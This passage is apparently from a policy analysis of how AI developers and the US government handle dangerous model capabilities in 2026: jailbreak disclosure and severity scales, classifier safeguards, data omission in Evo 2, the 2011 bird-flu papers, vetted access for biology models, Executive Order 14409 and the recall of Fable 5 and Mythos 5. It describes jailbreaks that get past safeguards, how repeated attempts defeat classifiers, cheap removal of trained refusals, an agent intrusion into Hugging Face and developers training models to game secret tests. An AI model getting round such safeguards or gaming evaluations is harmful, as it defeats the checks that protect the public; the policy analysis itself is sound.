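On this scale, the Amazon finding would probably have scored at or near 0, because much weaker models could do the same things. That score is reasonable, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in a scale that produced it. The scale also has the same "boiling frog" problem as marginal risk, because each more capable release makes the next jailbreak look less serious.

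Agreement on how severe jailbreaks are would fix only part of the problem with reporting them. Adam Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to fix it and don't guarantee they will act at all. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, so an unknown researcher probably fares worse. Anthropic now has a team watching for reports around the clock. It has promised to begin emergency measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, but has set no such deadline for less severe ones.

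The idea of a common scale has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. OpenAI said in September that it was helping to define one. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating system modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's. The proposal doesn't bind governments, so it would not by itself prevent another dispute like the one in June.

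### Whether safeguards can justify a general release

Anthropic justifies releasing Fable by arguing that safeguards block the model's dangerous uses and leave customers with nearly everything else. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the safeguards with allowing Anthropic to offer the model to all users. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to find that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

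The opposing view is that a single broad failure would undo the arrangement. Anthropic gives Mythos only to organisations it has checked, but anyone with a universal jailbreak for Fable would have much of the same model without any check. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported that some security experts doubted from the start that the guardrails would be enough. Anthropic could retrain its classifiers within days, but it could not take back any exploits the attacker had already obtained. Determined attackers do use public models. In late 2025, Anthropic disrupted a campaign in which suspected state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations.

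How much protection the layers add together depends on whether they fail independently. In the narrow-margin example, the classifier missed 10 malicious requests in a million. If the model itself refused nine out of ten of those, regardless of how they got past the classifier, only one would succeed. But a good jailbreak is designed to get past both, so all 10 could succeed.

Whether a block holds also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If a jailbreak works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Closing the account after five attempts would cut that to 5%, although the attacker could open another. A wide safety margin makes it harder to know which accounts to close. A security researcher who sends 100 harmless requests to a classifier with a 5% false-alarm rate will be blocked about five times, and so will look much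 like an attacker. Reducing false alarms therefore improves security as well as convenience, provided that the classifier still catches as many attacks.

On balance, the evidence supports a general release for cybersecurity, where most jailbreaks found so far have been minor and defenders can repair some of the damage from a brief failure. The case is weaker for any use in which one successful attack could kill many people, since even quick detection might come too late.

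The argument also applies only to models that stay on the developer's own service, because trained refusal is the only one of these layers that a downloaded copy keeps, and the Llama 2 experiment showed that it is cheap to remove.

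## Withholding part of the information: biological research and models

Safeguards like Fable 5's have to work on every request for as long as the model is on sale. A publisher who leaves the dangerous part out of a work before releasing it doesn't have to monitor how the work is used, but can't stop other people from putting that part back. Biologists have tried this approach with research papers and, more recently, with AI models trained on DNA.

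### The bird-flu papers of 2011

In 2011 two teams produced forms of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to judge how flu might spread among people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Until these experiments, nobody was sure that it could adapt to spread among mammals.

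The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers that autumn. It advised publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work, as quoted in Zimmer's *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*. The board thought this would preserve the benefits to society and keep the risks low, according to Asia Research News' *The NSABB explains its recommendations for influenza papers*.

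The advice had no legal force, like the NSA's review of cryptography papers in the 1980s. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reported that Fouchier's team disagreed with the advice but sent *Science* a revised version. The editor of *Nature* called the advice unprecedented and said public health depended on researchers having the full details. Fouchier had already made some of the information public by describing the work at a conference in September.

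The US government said it was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. But the World Health Organization (WHO) warned on 30 December that the research could undermine an international agreement on pandemic flu, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 transmissable research key documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012). Under that agreement, countries share flu samples in return for access to vaccines and other benefits. In February, 22 experts at a WHO meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full, as Butler reported in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

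The authors presented new data in Geneva and then revised their papers, so the US board met again on 29 and 30 March. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (NSABB, 2012) starts from the rule that research should be public unless someone could directly misuse it to cause a significant danger in the near term, or its possible harm is too great for any benefit to justify. All 18 voting members supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and they voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

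| Point in dispute over Fouchier's paper | Majority (12) | Minority (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse it soon? | No, because the viruses it described did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Yes, because they seemed to be both |
| Would it help to detect a pandemic early? | Possibly, by telling health officials which changes to look for | Not soon, because surveillance was too slow and natural viruses might evolve differently |
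| What would secrecy cost? | It could damage the cooperation that pandemic planning relies on | Cooperation matters, but publication would bring few benefits in the near term |

The majority said the final paper should still leave out anything that would enable a more dangerous virus. It also expected other findings too risky for wide release to emerge "in the very near future", and it wanted a way to inform selected researchers and health officials about them. The government had promised such a channel in December, but it still did not exist. This probably strengthened the case for publication, because keeping the details from the public also meant keeping them from people who might use them to prepare.

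The US government accepted the board's advice on 20 April, according to Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his final paper abroad, and granted one that month. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Something close to the missing channel appeared in 2025, when a team led by Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of how well DNA suppliers' safety screening handled AI-designed proteins. The team left the most sensitive material out of the paper and gave it to a nonprofit biosecurity organisation, which shares it with applicants it has checked.

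### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

Evo 2 is an AI model that predicts and generates DNA much as a language model predicts and generates text. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, built it with Stanford University, the chip company Nvidia and others. They trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. It can estimate, for instance, whether a mutation in a gene linked to breast cancer is harmful. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues published the model's weights, code and training data with their paper, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*.

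Because Evo 2's weights are open, its developers could not block dangerous requests after release. They instead excluded from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi) and kept viruses that infect only bacteria and similar single-celled organisms. In Stanford Engineering's *Generative AI tool marks milestone*, the developers explain that they wanted to prevent people from using Evo 2 to create new or more dangerous diseases.

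Evo 2's developers checked the effect of omitting viruses from the training data partly by measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between at each step. DNA has four letters, so a model that gives each letter an equal chance has a perplexity of 4. If it always gives the correct next letter a 50% chance, its perplexity is 2. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the omitted viruses, so it had learned little about their patterns.

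Brixi and colleagues also compared Evo 2's scores for mutated proteins with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins worked. Evo 2 did about as well as leading specialised models on bacterial and human proteins, but its scores for proteins from viruses that infect people did not correlate with the measurements. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that the model produced only random DNA when asked for sequences from the omitted viruses.

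These tests show that the omission worked in the model as released, but not how long it lasts once other people can change the model. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that leaving data out is not a dependable safeguard by itself when the weights are public. They note that the same approach has sometimes held up better in ordinary language models. According to ScienceBlog, Evo 2's developers also accept that safety will need continuing work as such models improve. A model that has regained some skill at predicting viral sequences is still far from producing a disease, which also takes laboratory work, but a developer deciding whether to publish can't treat the omission as permanent.

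Other developers have made different choices about what to withhold. The paper *Protein Set Transformer* lists several examples. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed viral sequences and certain dangerous pathogens from its training data. The public website for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, blocks a list of viral proteins that the host can change at any time. The paper's own model is for studying viruses, so its developers could hardly leave them out. They judged the risk to be low partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect people.

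### Proposals to match access to risk

Under managed access, a developer would decide who can use a biological model based on what the model can do. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) argues that a restriction should begin when tests find a specific dangerous ability, such as getting past an existing safeguard. The developer would name that ability in writing, along with the evidence it would need before releasing the model. A restriction on one named ability can be narrower and easier to lift than a restriction on a whole model.

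They also want tests to account for data that someone might add later, because training data affects what a model can do. Evo 2's developers, for example, weakened its performance on viruses just by changing its training data. Outsiders can inspect that data, but they can't easily judge a model that a company or government has trained on private data.

Choosing the early users is harder in biology than in cybersecurity. Anthropic could reach much of the world's important software through about 50 partners, but expertise in biological defence is spread across hospitals, public health laboratories, universities and companies that make DNA to order. Benjamin Trump and colleagues propose choosing people by their role, competence and accountability, and including institutions outside the developer's country. Otherwise, they warn, access would go to those with government connections and large cloud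 contracts. They also propose that independent auditors check the results, since a developer could use a safety restriction to protect its business.

### Vetted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, in April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires organisations seeking access to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff in a secure setting. At first only business customers in the United States could qualify. OpenAI opened access to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September.

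The model performed well enough to make access valuable. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, tested it on unpublished RNA sequences and compared its results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of ten attempts beat about 95% of the experts' scores at predicting what sequences do and 84% at designing them, although taking the best of ten overstates the model's typical performance. OpenAI also offers Rosalind Biodefense to trusted developers and government partners who work on pandemic preparedness and related problems.

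Anthropic was slower to give biologists access. In June it gave Mythos 5 to selected biology researchers as well as its Glasswing partners, according to HLTH (2026). Most professionals still had to wait. In late August, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that biology and chemistry researchers would be limited to its weaker Opus models for now. It was setting up an access programme with the US government and had just enrolled the first participants. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which also offers Opus and Sonnet models with looser limits on biology.

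For some researchers, the looser safeguards may matter more than the stronger model. On a test of designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target, Anthropic reports scores of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. If the safeguards keep blocking a drug designer's requests, an exemption for Opus alone could help a good deal.

### Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) says this was deliberate. The company's tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. A more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months to build, and Anthropic preferred to let people use Fable 5 for other subjects in the meantime.

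In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model after the August update. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give doctors more help with clinical work. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

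Anthropic keeps those blocks because good and bad projects can share many of the same steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Better-worded rules can therefore help patients and students more than they help virologists, who, like security researchers, need a way to show who they are.

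The 85% figure covers only requests that the classifier stopped. Anthropic says it confirmed that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but the post gives no rate. Outsiders also have little evidence for checking the underlying risk judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which covers chemical and biological risks, found that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of those risks for that model, although it had given outside reviewers a near-final version to assess several other risks. Anthropic's caution may well be right, but it also keeps honest biologists out, based largely on Anthropic's own evidence.

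### US policy on dangerous research

The US government now tries to prevent some research instead of editing the results. On 28 July 2026, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced the "U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research". Salgado (2026) reports in *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called it the first explicit federal ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties, and the dangerous kind could make a germ spread more easily or cause worse disease.

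The policy bars federal funding for seven kinds of research, according to *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. These include work that could help a germ spread or evade the immune system, reviving extinct germs, and creating "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. The rules appear to cover every pathogen, while earlier rules covered only listed ones. An independent board, rather than the funding agencies, will now review doubtful projects. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life sciences grants for five years.

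The US government would therefore probably not fund the ferret experiments today. The 2012 board had argued that officials should deal with such risks before a paper was ready to publish. An early ban avoids the awkward choice the board faced, but officials have to judge an experiment before anyone knows the results.

Even some scientists who want tighter rules dislike the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter control, told reporters that the policy could be either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would discourage infectious disease research generally. Their concern has some basis, since the government suspended 40 projects in 2025 and has not reinstated them. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

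Agencies had 120 days, until late November, to issue detailed guidance. The ban applies only to federally funded research. The administration also wants to control privately funded research, but needs Congress to pass a law to do so.

### What omission and access control cost

Omitting information affects every user equally. A plant scientist studying a crop virus gets no more help from Evo 2 than a would-be attacker does, and can't get an exemption by proving good intentions. But anyone can use the rest of the model without an application or a contract, and can keep using it if the developer closes down. Access control gives approved researchers most of what omission would remove, but it excludes people whose institutions can't meet the security conditions or whose governments have poor relations with the developer's government.

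| | Omission from a published work | Access control on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Everyone who needs the missing part | People who fail the checks or never apply |
| Who can restore what is missing | Anyone with enough skill and resources | The developer, one user at a time |
| How it fails | Someone adds the missing part back | A user lies, an account falls into the wrong hands, or a jailbreak works |

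A developer can publish a model trained without the dangerous data and keep a fuller version on its own servers for vetted users. This seems the better arrangement for biology, because vetted virus researchers could use the fuller version. Others could still alter the published version, so the developer would have to be comfortable with the capabilities a skilled group might restore.

### Why the body can't be patched

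A browser's maker can fix a flaw and send the new version to nearly every user within weeks, but nobody can do this for a weakness in the human immune system. A vaccine prepares the body for a particular germ, often for a limited time, but doesn't change the body's design, and each person has to receive it individually.

COVID-19 gives an idea of the best case so far for developing and distributing a vaccine. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, which was a record. At the end of 2021, only about half of the world's people had completed a first course. Even a 12-month head start would barely have covered that vaccine's development, and most people would not yet have received a dose.

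Defenders can still use the time to strengthen protections outside the body. DNA suppliers can update the software that checks orders, and laboratories can test whether their diagnostic methods would detect a new threat. Benjamin Trump and colleagues think the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for reviewing cyber models would be a poor guide for biology, where assessing a risk may take weeks or months. They would end a restriction only after defenders had finished a specific task, such as updating a screening system, or after the developer had publicly explained the remaining risk.

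## Government review before release and recall after it

Before 2026, the US government examined unreleased AI models mainly by asking their developers for access. It still relies on such requests, but in June it also used export law to take two models off the market.

### Testing by agreement

The requests go back to August 2024, when the body now called CAISI announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to MeriTalk, CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well. Like the earlier agreements, these allow CAISI to evaluate a model before and after release, and the developer may supply a version with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The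 Miami Herald reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

These agreements are voluntary, so a developer that disagreed with CAISI's findings could release its model anyway.

Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model* (2026) cites a May Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should do the testing. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to pause its public reports while it put a new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in his *CAISI Letter* (2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and noted that CAISI's reports on security flaws had warned American businesses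 away from models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI kept testing, and within weeks it had examined Fable 5's safeguards and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What Executive Order 14409 added

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for 90 days of access to new models. Trump rejected that draft in May, hours before a planned signing ceremony, because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026).

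The White House order sets out this sequence:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
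3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will get early access.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would fall outside it.

A developer can decline to take part in the program, but it can't opt out of the NSA's classification of its model. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that developers can't see or contest the test behind the classification. The order imposes no duties on developers of covered models, so the classification has little effect by itself. It could matter more if Congress or a large customer starts to rely on it.

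### When the 30 days begin

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to other trusted partners, which comes before general release. It sets no interval between the two releases. In this invented schedule, the partners have the model for 60 days before the public does. Many news reports instead described the 30 days as a period before public release, including an Associated Press story carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), and Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

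| Date | Under the order | As many reports described it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The government gets access | The government gets access |
| 31 March | Other trusted partners get access | The public gets access |
| 30 May | The public gets access | |

The difference matters to defenders. If attackers will have a comparable model by a fixed date, each day that only the government holds the model leaves partners one day less to repair software. Thirty days of exclusive government access would shorten a 180-day head start to 150 days. A browser maker that needs 60 days would still have ample time, but an organisation that needs 160 would finish too late.

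A developer could avoid the loss by handing over the model while still working on it, which may be what Sacks had in mind. In August, however, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which leaves less time for review and development to overlap. Testing a nearly finished model gives a more accurate result, because further training can change what a model can do.

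The clause that rules out mandatory licences, permits and preclearance limits only what the order's section on frontier models authorises. The order separately preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, including export control.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The same order created Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the government launched in July. The Treasury manages it, with contributions from CISA, the Defense Department, open-source developers and companies that run critical infrastructure. It is meant to keep organisations from duplicating each other's code scans, check that reported flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and distribute fixes.

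CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that outsiders submit flaws through a platform the government developed with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Gold Eagle also uses closed models such as Mythos to search for flaws.

This could relieve some of the pressure on volunteer maintainers. If five companies scan the same library and find the same flaw, its maintainer could receive one checked report instead of five unchecked ones. But the maintainer still has to fix the flaw, and duplicates are only part of the backlog. The White House (2026) said in its launch announcement that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws, but did not say how many it had received or helped to fix.

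A central list of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to spies and thieves. The order gives the NSA a part in setting up the clearinghouse, and the NSA uses such flaws to gather intelligence. Neither the order nor the announcement sets a rule on whether the agency may exploit a reported flaw before a fix is ready, which a company might want to know before reporting one.

### The unpublished framework

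The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework for carrying out the review. A White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies, including those three, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

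The White House decided not to publish the framework. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, and many observers had expected to see it. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in each review. The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.

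The framework excludes open models, which nobody can recall, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. On the day companies learned this, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but it is unclear whose employees this means. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took it to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework goes further than the order, which doesn't mention a company's internal use of its models. It would also address a real danger, because an unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But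 the wording could equally refer to government employees, which would make the provision an ordinary precaution against leaks.

It is also unclear who can be a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking with the leading developers. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that his remarks did not show that the pre-release programme was running. An agency can also get access by buying a subscription, and Kosiba did not say whether any company had handed over an unreleased model. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according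 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

None of this existed yet when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on Tuesday 9 June. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had nonetheless brought in US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who all helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards.

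At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

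On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that defend networks or run infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though it was the version with stronger safeguards. Anthropic knew who the Mythos users were and could give officials a list, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable. The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It had been open to the public for three days before becoming unavailable for 19.

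After the controls were lifted, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, American and foreign. Quartz reported on 9 July that the model remained limited to a narrow set of American organisations.

### Why a bar on foreigners shut out everyone

The deemed-export rule treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, if a laboratory in Ohio would need a licence to send a controlled design to India, it generally needs one to show the design in Ohio to an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa. US permanent residents normally don't count as foreign under these rules. Anthropic's account of the June letter refers to "any foreign national" and doesn't make clear whether permanent residents could have kept access.

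The doctrine is easier to apply to a blueprint than to a hosted model. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question never receives the model's weights, so it is debatable whether the customer has received controlled technology. The June order made that question irrelevant for these two models by barring access itself.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as requests came in. An IP address suggests where a customer is, but it can't distinguish an Indian engineer in Ohio from an American one. Many requests also come through software that other companies have built on Claude, and for those Anthropic sees the company's account, not the individual user. If one user in 20 is a foreign national, an account shared by 50 people has a 92% chance of including at least one, so closing only the accounts with foreign users would have closed nearly all the large ones.

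Even a perfect check would not have solved the problem quickly, because the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig warned other companies that they could break such an order without noticing. A sales tool might automatically pass an employee's question to a restricted model or switch to the newest model.

### The evidence behind the recall

According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. Officials at first described the evidence to Anthropic only verbally. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it.

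Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the weaker models that matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk, and anyone in China who lost access to Fable 5 could have used a Chinese model for the same job.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some outsiders agreed. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Stamos works for an AI security company, so he has some interest in the matter too. Anthropic says CAISI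 judged the original safeguards favourably, which also counts against the order because CAISI belongs to the department that issued it.

The government had reasons to be careful. Anthropic had put Fable 5 on sale only two months after calling a model of its class too dangerous for general release, and within days officials heard that someone had got past the safeguards. They could not have known that weekend how broadly the technique worked. A hosted model can also be switched back on, so a mistaken recall does less harm than a mistaken decision to leave a dangerous model running. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition.

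This justifies a short suspension better than it justifies the order the government wrote. A jailbreak that works for a foreign criminal also works for an American one, so even if Anthropic had been able to bar only foreign nationals, much of the danger would have remained and foreign defenders would have lost access. The full shutdown stopped every attacker from using the two models, but it also stopped defenders, including parts of the NSA. The main technical remedy was a new classifier, which Anthropic could have built while the model stayed online or during a pause that officials requested.

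Anthropic objected more broadly to the recall standard, arguing that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps and that no company can safely release a strong model if one gap is enough for a recall. The objection is sound as long as the gap really is narrow.

Some critics suspected a political motive. Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or reflected extreme caution about national security. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence for the second explanation.

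### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol broadly, but on 26 June it instead gave the model to about 20 partners, at the government's request. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that officials saw a list. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Altman was in the negotiations, so his description is probably more accurate than the published one.

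CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman described the process to CNBC as a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. The commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director took part. The administration then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
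|---|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Issued an export-control order | Issued the same order | Made a request |
| When | Three days after general release | Three days after release to partners | Before any release |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody | Nobody for 14 days, then approved US organisations | About 20 partners |
| When the restriction eased | 1 July | In stages from 26 June | 9 July |

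The request was much less disruptive than the order because it lasted 13 days and held back a model that customers had not yet built anything on. But the customer list went beyond Executive Order 14409, which provides for a developer and the government to choose early partners together and does not mention approving ordinary customers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat co-sponsoring a bill on AI, described the arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI accepted it as a short-term step but said it should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

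The government may also have had a financial interest. On the day of the release, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was discussing the government possibly taking a stake in the company. A government that owned part of OpenAI would gain from approving its models quickly, and perhaps from delaying its competitors' models. There is no evidence that this affected the review of Sol, but public rules would make such suspicions easier to test.

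### Models the public never heard about

VandeHei reported on 6 December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the NSA's reviews to a secret regulatory regime. He also thought the government had handled the encryption findings sensibly.

It is unclear how much this adds to the public record. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would count as models the government pulled back, and GPT-5.6 Sol might too, so "several" could include few others. "Rejected" suggests something more, because the government eventually approved all three. It could mean that officials told a company not to release a model at all, or that they sent one back for better safeguards.

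The legal basis for a rejection is just as unclear, since Executive Order 14409 does not authorise one. A company might still accept the decision because it fears another export-control order, wants federal contracts, or agrees that its model isn't ready.

VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with enough skilled staff to test the strongest models and deal with an encryption crisis. CAISI's record of more than 40 evaluations suggests he exaggerates a little, although the NSA certainly knows more about attacking well-defended networks. The main objection to the NSA's role is that the agency works in secret. Trahan said that oversight of AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

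### Whether the criteria should be secret

A secret test is harder to game. Developers who can see the questions can train a model to do well or badly on them, and the answers may also end up in its training data by accident. OpenAI faced this second problem when it tested Astra on public flaws that the model might have memorised. The NSA may also want to use unpublished flaws or copy the defences of real military networks, and publishing such a test would directly help attackers.

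Officials don't have to share a model's score or the number of tasks in the test, so nobody outside can tell whether a decision was right. Imagine a benchmark of 40 hacking tasks with a threshold of 20. A model with a 45% chance of solving each task would solve 18 on average, but by luck alone it would reach 20 or more nearly a third of the time. A developer that saw its score and the number of tasks could ask for another run. Without those details, it may learn that its model is covered without learning how close the result was.

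Secrecy could also favour the companies that officials consulted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the draft framework, while firms that weren't invited could not find out what it required. Nolan reports that smaller developers and those that publish their weights fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Some of these developers don't know whether they could submit a model. Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger regulation than Thierer, objected that rules meant to protect the public don't work if only technology companies can read them.

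The argument for secrecy applies to the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but not to the procedure. The White House could publish who takes part in a review, how long they have, what a developer can do if it disagrees and how many models officials have reviewed or held back, without helping anyone cheat on the tests or carry out an attack. The government's rule on imaging satellites already sets public tiers and deadlines, even though officials may rely on classified assessments. Its policy on software flaws lists the factors that officials must weigh while keeping individual cases secret.

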